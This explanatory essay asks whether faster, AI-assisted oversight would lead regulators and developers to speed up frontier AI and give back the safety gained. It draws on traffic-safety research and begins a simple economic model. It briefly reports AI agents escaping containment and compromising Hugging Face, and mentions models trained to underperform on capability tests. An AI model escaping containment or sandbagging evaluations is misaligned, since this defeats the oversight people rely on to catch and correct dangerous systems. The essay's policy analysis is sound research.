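# Risk compensation when AI-assisted oversight is used to justify faster AI deployment

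## What does it mean for better oversight to justify faster AI?

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, which offsets some of the safety the brakes added. Economists and psychologists have argued about the size of the effect since the 1970s, mostly in the context of road traffic. The same question arises when people treat better oversight of AI as a reason to let it advance faster.

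Oversight means the testing, auditing, monitoring and decision-making that let regulators, outside evaluators or developers themselves check AI systems and hold them back. In AI-assisted oversight, AI systems do part of that work, such as running tests, reading documents or drafting decisions. An agency that used to need eight weeks to test a new model might then need two. If the government then lets companies release models four times as often, it is far from clear that anyone is safer, because the agency has other work besides testing and everyone who relies on its verdicts has less time between models.

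### Why people want to pace AI

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance or how fast companies deploy them. The word became common in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,224 signatures when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and by August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, counted more than 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the text. By one early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's.

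The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but capabilities might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, partly to strengthen oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate because it allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down.

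Some signatories gave their own reasons. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that work to reduce the risks may not keep up with development, and that international competition will leave very little margin for error. A signatory at Google DeepMind, named only as Xerxes, said that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By September, Amodei was asking for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's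 could have done catastrophic damage. Under his proposal, companies would not halt development but would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation.

Companies have trouble slowing down alone because they face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone cooperate. A lab that slows down by itself loses ground and may not make the world much safer. This explains the appeal to governments, which can bind every lab at once.

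### Why institutions look like the constraint

A fast pace of AI development is a problem only relative to other work that moves more slowly. In the *Technical primer* of November 2026, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests advanced models, identify that slower work as measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and developing and testing mitigations. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko made a similar point about private auditors, whose methods are changing more slowly than the systems they evaluate.

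Legislatures are slower still. In June 2026, a month before the letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because their powers are grave. He wants more oversight of AI than exists now. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block or reverse a release. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States.

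Amodei does want regulators to approve drugs and other things that AI helps to invent sooner, but he explicitly contrasts these products with AI itself. For these products, he worries more about regulators holding back progress than about risks they might miss. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects the number of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm it. He suggests that agencies prepare by setting standards now for when an AI simulation may replace an animal test or part of a clinical trial. Readers can easily miss the distinction between these products and AI itself, because the complaint that approval takes too long sounds the same for a cancer drug as for a new frontier model.

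### Why some people want AI to speed institutions up

If institutions are the slow part, AI might speed them up. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought more than a year before the letter, makes the fullest case for this. Vaintrob argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in its use of AI. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense held 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies, including those that would oversee AI companies. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen, because an agency that stays a fixed number of months behind falls further behind in capability whenever progress accelerates.

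Vaintrob gives three reasons to close the gap:

- Agencies will need more capacity to deal with dangers that AI creates, and without better tools for checking compliance, companies may take consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise.
- Democratic institutions may lose influence to whichever groups use AI well, including the companies that sell it.
- A government that waits will probably adopt AI in a rush after some crisis, with less testing and fewer safeguards.

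For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards, could test new AI systems rapidly, and the office that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the wider background by listing problems the world would face if AI progressed very fast, such as new weapons and the legal standing of digital beings. Many of these problems are unlikely to turn out well unless somebody has prepared for them.

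Vaintrob also warns that hasty government adoption of AI could backfire. Heavier use would probably draw more investment into AI development, and rival governments might see it as a threat and speed up their own programmes. Either effect could leave less time for safety research. Officials who work with AI every day may also stop noticing its risks, or come to want more automation than the government can safely handle. All this can happen without anyone deciding that better oversight justifies letting AI companies go faster.

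Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, makes the more general case for using AI to improve safety. He names three things that keep AI development safe: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. Capable AI can strengthen all three. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which capable AI helps build more capable AI and another in which safe access to AI improves safety. He wants people to use the safety loop to "either outpace or restrain" the capabilities loop. These aims are quite different, because outpacing lets capabilities grow at full speed as long as safety grows faster, while restraint slows capabilities down.

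### Who ties a faster pace to better oversight

The clearest statement of the link between better oversight and faster AI is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. One option it describes is a cap on the risk that a company may create in a given period, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies could advance capabilities when they had a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The group counts this as an advantage, because moving ahead when it is safe gives people more time to use capable AI for safety research and for improving institutions. It also expects automated AI auditors to help catch companies that train their models to do badly on capability tests. The proposal therefore has nearly all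 the elements of the worry about risk compensation, since AI helps the overseers and a favourable assessment lets the developer advance further.

IFP ties speed to safety work more loosely. The government would define which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research that makes further automation safe enough to continue. IFP acknowledges that AI paced in this way might still improve much faster than it does today. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, similarly expresses hope that, with the right preparation, capabilities could progress faster than now while the risks stay manageable. Both justify faster progress by safety and preparation in general, of which faster regulators are only one part.

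Others imply the link without stating it. In his September essay, Amodei asks for a slower pace so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and a reader may infer that faster prevention would require less slowing. Pachocki wrote, in a passage Axios quoted, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Better monitoring would presumably change that verdict, though he did not promise this. Carlsmith's use of "outpace" implies the same link.

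The letter does not propose faster AI in exchange for better oversight. Its signatories want time to strengthen oversight, and they leave open what should happen to the pace afterward. Vaintrob wants a better-equipped government but does not propose faster AI in return, and lists acceleration among the dangers. Amodei's June essay asks for faster drug approval and stricter treatment of AI. So only a minority of these proposals explicitly trade better oversight for faster AI. The trade is still worth examining because a government that adopted both Vaintrob's tools and the AI Futures Project's cap would have made it, even if no official had argued for it in those terms.

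### Risk compensation, risk homeostasis and offset

Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect after the economist Sam Peltzman, is the claim that people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more riskily, even if only slightly. Risk homeostasis, a theory of the psychologist Gerald Wilde, is the much stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. If Wilde is right, a safety measure that doesn't change the accepted level won't reduce risk in the long run. Somebody can accept risk compensation and reject risk homeostasis. The difference matters for policy because a safety measure can still be worth adopting if people offset a small part of its benefit, but not if they offset all of it.

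The offset measures how much of a gain people lose in this way. It is the share of an expected safety gain lost to changed behaviour:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall expected with unchanged behaviour)

Suppose engineers expect a measure to cut risk by 40%, but risk falls by only 30%. The offset is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. If risk does not fall at all, the offset is 100%, which is what risk homeostasis predicts. If risk rises by 10%, the "fall" is −10% and the offset is 125%, so the measure has left people worse off. An offset of 25% still leaves three quarters of the expected benefit, so showing that people respond to a safety measure is not enough to show that it failed, though critics sometimes treat it as enough.

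The formula is harder to apply to AI than to cars. Traffic researchers can count deaths before and after a change, but nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes, so both the expected and the actual fall in risk have to be estimated. Another difficulty is that the pace of AI may also rise because of competition or new computing power. Extra risk from those sources is not an offset, so the calculation should include only the acceleration caused by better oversight.

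### The worry as an argument

With these terms in hand, the worry about AI-assisted oversight takes four steps:

1. AI makes oversight faster.
2. The permitted pace of AI rises in response.
3. Risk depends on pace relative to all of oversight, and not only its fastest part.
4. So the safety gain from faster oversight may shrink, vanish or reverse.

Suppose an agency receives a new model every 12 weeks. Testing takes six weeks, and reviewing the results, consulting outsiders and reaching a decision take another four. That leaves a safety margin of two weeks in which somebody can notice and correct a mistake before it does serious harm. AI then cuts testing to one week with no change in quality. If models still arrive every 12 weeks, the margin grows to seven weeks, and the agency is much better able to catch mistakes in time.

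Now suppose that the government shares the benefit with industry and allows a new model every seven weeks. The margin is back to two weeks, and each model gets the same care as before, but the agency now handles about seven models a year instead of about four. If each model carries the same risk as before, yearly risk has risen by some 70%, so the offset is above 100%. If the agency had added the saved time to its margin, risk would have fallen. If the government instead allows a new model every four weeks, the agency falls steadily behind, because it needs five weeks of work for each one.

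A defender of faster AI would dispute some of the example's assumptions. Models released more often may each be a smaller step and so carry less risk. The review and the decision may also speed up, leaving no slow stage to cause problems. The second step is a prediction about politics, and a government could instead adopt the new tools and keep the permitted pace the same, or raise it by only part of what the tools would allow.

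Competition gives another reason to doubt the second step. If companies will accelerate whatever regulators do, better oversight does not make them faster, and refusing to improve it would leave the same fast AI with weaker checks. This seems right wherever there is no binding limit on pace. The worry applies once a limit exists or is seriously discussed, because officials might then relax it when oversight looks better. Vaintrob adds that slow procedures are also dangerous, since agencies drop safety measures they lack the capacity to carry out, especially in a crisis. Together, these points defeat the idea that oversight should stay slow for safety's sake, but they do not show that gains in oversight should be used to speed up AI.

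The argument assumes that better oversight will substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about advanced AI, questioned this in comments on the letter that thezvi quoted. He asked how oversight is supposed to solve the problem once AI systems improve themselves. If better oversight hardly reduces the danger from such systems, the expected fall in risk is close to zero, and using it to justify going faster adds risk with almost nothing to offset it.

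### Three routes to an offset

People may feel safer than they are. Vaintrob describes officials who grow used to AI and stop noticing its risks, and also argues that clumsy safeguards can raise risk by giving the appearance of safety while the underlying problem remains. AI-assisted testing seems prone to this. A report on ten thousand automated tests looks more thorough than a report on fifty manual ones, even if all ten thousand miss the same fault. Accurate information about what the new tools can and cannot detect helps limit this kind of offset.

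People may also judge the risk correctly and accept more of it because they want what speed brings. IFP insists that slowing AI is not a decision to take lightly, because it might delay cures and economic growth. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who gives up part of a safety gain to get medicines sooner has not made a mistake, any more than a driver who uses better brakes to reach a hospital faster. The usual objection to such a trade is that the company choosing to move faster collects much of the benefit, while the risk of a serious failure falls on people who had no part in the decision. Better information will not prevent this offset, because the people choosing speed already judge the risk correctly.

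In the remaining route, a rule can turn each gain in oversight into permission to go faster. A risk ceiling, for example, caps the estimated risk that a developer may create in a given period but doesn't otherwise limit its speed. Suppose the cap is 1% a year, a developer is already at it, and better oversight halves the estimated risk of each new model. The developer may now release about twice as many models, and if it does, estimated risk returns to 1%. The offset is 100%, even though nobody has misjudged anything or grown careless. If the assessors overrated the improvement, true risk is now higher than at the start.

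Wilde's thermostat is a disputed theory about people, but a risk ceiling works like a thermostat by design if developers take all the risk it allows. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that its level matters more than the offset. A strict ceiling with a full offset may leave the world safer than a loose one with none, and developers have a reason to invest in safety if doing so lets them move faster. This is a strong argument if the assessors' estimates are good. Studies of drivers can help show how often people misjudge their safety or knowingly trade it away, but they are little help in predicting the offset under a ceiling, because that depends on how officials write and enforce the rule.

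## How much safety do people give back by taking more risk?

Most research on how individuals respond to safety measures concerns driving, because drivers can easily go faster in a safer car and governments record road deaths. Estimates of how much of the safety benefit drivers give back run from zero to more than 100%. Part of that range reflects real differences, since drivers respond to some measures much more than to others, but a good deal of it comes from what researchers chose to count.

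### Peltzman's result and the dispute over it

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and several other safety features. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the rules had not saved lives, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

Vrolix (2006) describes Peltzman's method in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the research on drivers. Peltzman took US accident data from 1947 to 1972 and used the years before regulation to estimate how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, youth, speed, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He wrote that "auto safety regulation has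 not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians and that crashes causing property damage had increased. Both findings fit the idea that people took more risks when driving safer cars.

In Peltzman's theory, drivers accept more risk in exchange for what he called "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, some recklessness). A device that makes crashes more survivable reduces the risk that comes with intensity, so drivers choose more of it. The theory does not predict how much more. A driver might give back a tenth of the safety gain by driving faster, or all of it, and the figure of about 100% came entirely from the comparison with the projected death rate. If the projection was too low by as many deaths as the rules prevented, the rules would seem to have done nothing even if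 they worked exactly as engineers hoped.

Critics disputed the projection. According to *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, Peltzman chose some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones, and his equations were too unstable to predict anything when the critics rebuilt them. His results across places also disagreed with his results over time. Peltzman replied, but other evidence went against him. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. A later analysis of 236,000 vehicles, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions between regulated cars and pedestrians, motorcyclists and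 cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarises, extended the data to 1981 and added factors that Peltzman had omitted, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. A partial offset seems to fit the early evidence best. Peltzman made a milder claim in a companion monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how HIV researchers use the idea of risk compensation, calls his results erroneous. That is a fair criticism of the 100% figure, but it is too harsh on the idea that drivers respond at all.

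### Wilde's target and the unit of risk

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, as Vrolix describes it, predicts that people will offset virtually all of a safety measure's benefit unless the measure changes the level of risk they accept, which Wilde calls their target. Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head fell sharply at once, and accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. Drivers presumably felt endangered and took more care until they got used to the new side of the road. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but the switch was not a safety measure, so it cannot show that people cancel the benefit of one.

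Long-run trends are hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that the rate of car deaths in the United States fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to a fall of more than 90%. The theory could account for this if Americans came to tolerate less risk over those 90 years, but nobody can check whether they did, because the theory gives no way to measure how much risk people will tolerate. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, objects that the theory's formal models seem impossible to verify and that studies of accidents before and after a new law usually lack controls.

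How much safety people give back also depends on whether they hold risk constant per mile, per hour or per year. An article from the Cato Institute distinguishes the risk of a particular activity from the risk a person accumulates over a month or a year. Someone can make each trip safer and still end the year with the same total risk by taking more trips.

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year at an average of 40 mph, and her risk of dying is 10 per billion miles. A new device would halve that risk if she changed nothing. Instead she drives at 50 mph and, because trips are quicker, takes a job further away and covers 16,000 miles a year. Her risk is then 6 per billion miles.

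| Unit | Risk before | Risk after | Fall | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion miles | 10 | 6 | 40% | 20% |
| Per billion hours | 400 | 300 | 25% | 50% |
| Per million such drivers per year | 100 | 96 | 4% | 92% |

An engineer looking at the per-mile figure would call the device a success, while Wilde could cite the yearly figure to claim near-perfect homeostasis. Real statistics can also be read both ways. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* shows that the number of US road deaths had no clear trend between 1983 and 1997, while deaths per mile fell.

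AI risk can be measured per model or per year. When companies release more models, the risk per year can rise even if the risk per model falls. For an irreversible accident, the total risk over time is what matters, so an assessor who reports only the risk per model will understate how much safety companies give back by releasing more models.

### Taxis with better brakes

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before. Researchers were later able to test this with antilock brakes, which prevent the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard.

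In the best-known test, Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had antilock brakes and the rest were otherwise identical. Vrolix reports that over several years, the cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with antilock brakes went faster, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lanes and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. In a further year of the company's records, accidents were about equally common and equally severe in both kinds of cab, but the cabs with antilock brakes had more of them on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

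Taken at face value, this is an offset of about 100%. The identical cabs make the comparison unusually well controlled. Still, accidents are rare, and one company's fleet may be too small to show a modest benefit. Taxi drivers also earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they have a stronger reason than most people to use better brakes to drive faster.

Sagberg and colleagues measured the safety margin directly by filming taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the rest, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. These measurements do not show how many extra crashes resulted.

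Risk-taking may not explain all of the missing benefit. Evans and Gerrish compared crashes between two vehicles in five US states. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because following cars with ordinary brakes could not stop as quickly. That explanation doesn't require any driver to have changed their behaviour. On dry roads, moving cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front, which suggests that their drivers followed more closely or drove faster.

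### Seat-belt laws

Britain's seat-belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. According to Vrolix's summary, Harvey and Durbin found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. This looks like Peltzman's shift of harm to people outside the car. But this was a single change in the law in one country, so something else could have been responsible, and Harvey and Durbin were careful not to rule that out.

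Cohen and Einav had a better setting, because US states adopted belt laws at different times, starting in December 1984. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, including roadside surveys of how many people wore belts. They examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's seat belts cannot protect. If belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise with belt use.

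In the simplest comparison, people seem to drive less carefully when they wear seat belts. But people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern without any carelessness. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. The pattern disappeared, and they found no significant evidence of compensation.

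Their estimate does not rule out a small rise in deaths outside cars. It implies that a 10% rise in belt use goes with about 0.4% fewer of these deaths, but the margin of error runs from roughly 3% fewer to 2% more. About seven occupants died for every person killed outside a car in those years, so even a 2% increase would offset only about a fifth of the lives that belts saved inside cars.

The test also misses drivers whose carelessness endangers only themselves and their passengers. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. If compensation explained the whole shortfall, the offset would be between 46% and 73%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and crash less often, so belts save fewer of them than they would of average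 drivers.

Maheshri and Winston put more weight on behaviour. They note that studies using crash tests and police reports find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies using state-level data find about 10%. Crash tests leave out drivers' reactions, and police reports omit everyone who avoided a crash. These criticisms are persuasive, but the gap between the figures exaggerates the offset because, as they acknowledge, the studies estimate different things. A belt may cut its wearer's risk of death by 45%, but if half of all drivers already wear one, a 10% rise in belt use should cut deaths by only about 3%. Cohen and Einav found a fall of about 1.3%, less than half of what engineers would expect. That shortfall is large, but much smaller than a drop from 45% to 10% suggests.

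More recent data support Cohen and Einav's main result. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and then extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no rise in deaths outside cars, but when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a rise after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement. Some compensation is therefore still possible, but a full offset is very hard to reconcile with such a persistent fall in occupant deaths.

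### Airbags, helmets and racing cars

State averages can hide differences between drivers. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individuals instead, using records of more than 1,300 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, according to HealthDay's *Car Safety Improvements May Not Be Working* (2006). Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes, which should have biased the results in the devices' favor. Yet the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

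The inference is plausible, but it rests on the failure to find a safety benefit. Mannering described the devices' technological benefits as modest, and a sample of this size could easily miss a modest benefit even if nobody drove any faster. Other studies of airbags conflict. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, cite one study in which drivers with airbags were more aggressive and endangered others, and another that attributed this to the kind of people who chose airbags.

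Their fairly recent survey of the literature describes mixed results for one device after another. One study found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, concluded that helmets protect cyclists and found only limited evidence of any harm. Driver-assistance systems warn drivers of hazards or take over part of the driving. In one simulation, their real benefit was almost 50% below the ideal, but they still prevented 13 to 30% of crashes.

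NASCAR, the US stock-car series, is a useful case because drivers have an obvious motive to turn safety into speed and officials record every race. Econlib quotes a summary of a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison that found more accidents per race when drivers had better protection. This doesn't show how much of the added safety drivers gave back, since they can crash more often and still get hurt less. Racing drivers also compete for a living, so they may resemble AI developers more closely than commuters do.

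Vertlib and colleagues' own research concerns systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the car in front or approach a pedestrian. They matched Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 to 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. Car models with these systems received roughly 11 to 14% more tickets. Once the researchers accounted for parking tickets, their proxy for a general readiness to break rules, the increase appeared only among models whose drivers were prone to violations. The data cover car models rather than individual drivers, and people who intend to drive fast may prefer well-equipped cars. Even so, the results suggest that the offset can be small on average but large among the least careful drivers.

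Automation can also reduce attention without any increase in speed. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but 1990s designs did not detect stationary objects. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using the system reacted too late to a stationary queue and hit it more often than drivers without the system, even though they knew the system's limits. In another, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. More advanced systems seem to do better overall. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) uses records of every registered car and accident in Texas to test whether driver assistance has improved safety. Maheshri and Winston write that there is now credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths.

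### Better visibility and faster driving

When drivers can see further, they may use the extra warning to stop in good time or to go faster. Ward and Wilde tested this in 1996 at a railway crossing without barriers, where drivers had a poor view of the track. They recorded approach speeds, braking and head movements before and after the view was improved. With the better view, drivers approached faster, and Ward and Wilde found no demonstrable gain in safety. Driving did not change in any comparable way at a second crossing they observed, where the view stayed the same.

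That is an offset of about 100%, as Wilde's theory predicts. But the study covered only one improved crossing and measured safety by how people approached it, because accidents at a single crossing are too rare to count. A driver who can see a long stretch of track may also be safer in ways that approach speed does not reflect.

Drivers in Norway also responded to better visibility, but with a different net result. Assum and colleagues recorded the speeds of 273,780 vehicles on a road before and after lighting was installed, with daytime traffic and an unlit section of the road as comparisons. With the lights on, drivers went faster on straights and in bends, reported being somewhat less alert, and made larger steering corrections. These changes offset only part of the benefit. Vrolix cites a systematic review by Elvik in which lighting a previously dark road was associated with 64% fewer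 fatal accidents at night and 28% fewer injury accidents. These figures are based on actual accidents, so they already include any safety drivers gave back. However, about a fifth of the estimates in the review showed accidents increasing.

A safety measure can leave people worse off. In San Diego, Herms compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Vehicles hit about twice as many pedestrians per person crossing at the painted ones. Paint may make pedestrians feel protected without making drivers more careful. A later study of 2,000 sites in 30 US cities found no difference on two-lane roads, but more crashes at painted crossings on busy roads with several lanes. On those roads, a driver in one lane may stop while a driver in the next does not. The harm therefore depends on the road as well as on the pedestrian's false confidence.

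### Hedlund's conditions applied to AI developers

In an injury-prevention lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund described compensation as people "using up" additional safety through riskier actions. According to Vrolix, he proposed four conditions that make it likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. If any condition is missing, Hedlund expects little or no compensation. These are rules of thumb drawn from a mixed literature, so they can help identify where compensation might occur at an AI company but can't be used to estimate its size.

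Drivers notice improved brakes whenever they press the pedal, but they don't notice an airbag until they crash. This may be why several researchers found more compensation for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce the harm they cause. In a go-cart experiment, people who first drove without a seat belt sped up after putting one on. An AI developer would notice if a government test took two weeks instead of eight, but might hardly notice if the test got better at detecting hidden faults, unless one of its own models failed. Developers are therefore likely to respond more readily to faster oversight than to more thorough oversight.

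**Effect.** A measure can change how hard a task is or how safe people feel while doing it. Quicker testing makes the task easier, because a company can plan releases closer together. It may also make people feel safer, and an approval, like the San Diego crossings, can reassure people without protecting them much.

Companies have a motive to release models sooner, because doing so brings revenue and an advantage over rivals. Their leaders also have reasons for caution, and some have publicly asked for a slower pace. Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation* treats a motive as necessary but not sufficient for compensation. Motives also vary, and the Israeli tickets suggest that the people most inclined to take risks may account for most of the offset. If one company in five speeds up, it can set the pace for the others.

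**Freedom.** Hedlund expects no compensation where a rule tightly controls behaviour. Drivers have a lot of freedom because police enforce most traffic laws only loosely. An AI developer could use better oversight to speed up releases if officials relaxed the limit on releases whenever oversight improved, but not if the limit were fixed and well enforced. Governments can do more about this condition than about the others.

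A limit on releases would not stop developers from taking less care, though. Norwegian drivers became less alert as well as faster, and a speed limit can only prevent the speeding. A developer that expects a good government laboratory to catch its mistakes might spend less on its own testing. Economists call this moral hazard: one party takes less care because another bears the loss and cannot easily observe the lapse. Something similar may happen in ordinary workplaces. Klick and Stratmann (2003) found in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace* that more safety inspections led to higher death rates. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how much care developers take, as well as how fast they go.

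### Where drivers and developers differ

Drivers bear much of the risk they create. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about seven in eight people who died on US roads were car occupants. Traynor notes in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* that studies disagree about whether drivers who compensate do more harm to others, but fear for their own lives gives drivers a reason to keep at least some of any safety gain. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. But a company that hardly feared the risk to begin with has little reason to change its pace when the risk falls, so developers won't necessarily give back more safety than drivers do. A developer like this will speed up mainly if somebody lets it, so how much safety it gives back may depend more on regulators than on its own attitude to risk.

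In traffic, the driver who feels safer is also the one who speeds up. With AI, a regulator may feel safer and raise the limit on deployment speed, and a company may then deploy as fast as the new limit allows, even though its own view of the danger has not changed. Hedlund's conditions would not cover the regulator's part of this response, even if they described each company perfectly.

Drivers also get constant practice. They brake hard, skid a little or nearly hit somebody, and they learn roughly how much margin they have. A developer may see minor failures, but it may learn little from them about a kind of disaster that has never happened. It will judge how much safety it has gained largely from tests and expert opinion, so an error in those could go uncorrected for a long time.

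A developer that releases more models uses up more of its overseers' limited time, so the faster pace can weaken the oversight that justified it. This differs from driving, where a driver who speeds up still has the seat belt on every trip.

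## When would AI developers give back all of a safety gain?

A simple model can show which features of an AI developer's situation affect its response to safer AI, though crash records cannot show what that response would be. The economist Philip Trammell modeled a developer that has no rivals and knows the risk exactly. Even this developer may respond to a safety improvement by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely.

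### One developer with no rivals

In Trammell's model, capability (C) measures how powerful the developer's AI is and how widely the developer deploys it. Safety work (S) measures how much other people have done to make such systems safe. The AI either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−C/S) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C/S. Survival is certain if the developer builds nothing, and it becomes less likely as capability rises. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so doubling the safety work lets the developer have twice the capability at the same risk.

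A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer. If everyone survives, its payoff is k + C, where k is the value it places on a world without its AI. Its expected payoff is therefore

exp(−C/S) × (k + C)

Adding capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(k + C) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until these rates are equal, at C = S − k, where the probability of survival is exp(k/S − 1). If S is below k, the developer builds nothing, because even a little capability would lower the chance of survival by a larger proportion than it would raise the payoff.

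Now let safety work double from 2 to 4:

| Developer | Capability | Survival before | Survival after, if capability had not changed | Actual survival after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 → 3 | 61% | 78% | 47% | 178% |
| k = 0 | 2 → 4 | 37% | 61% | 37% | 100% |
| k = −1 | 3 → 5 | 22% | 47% | 29% | 75% |
| k = 1, capability at most 1 | 1 → 1 | 61% | 78% | 78% | 0% |

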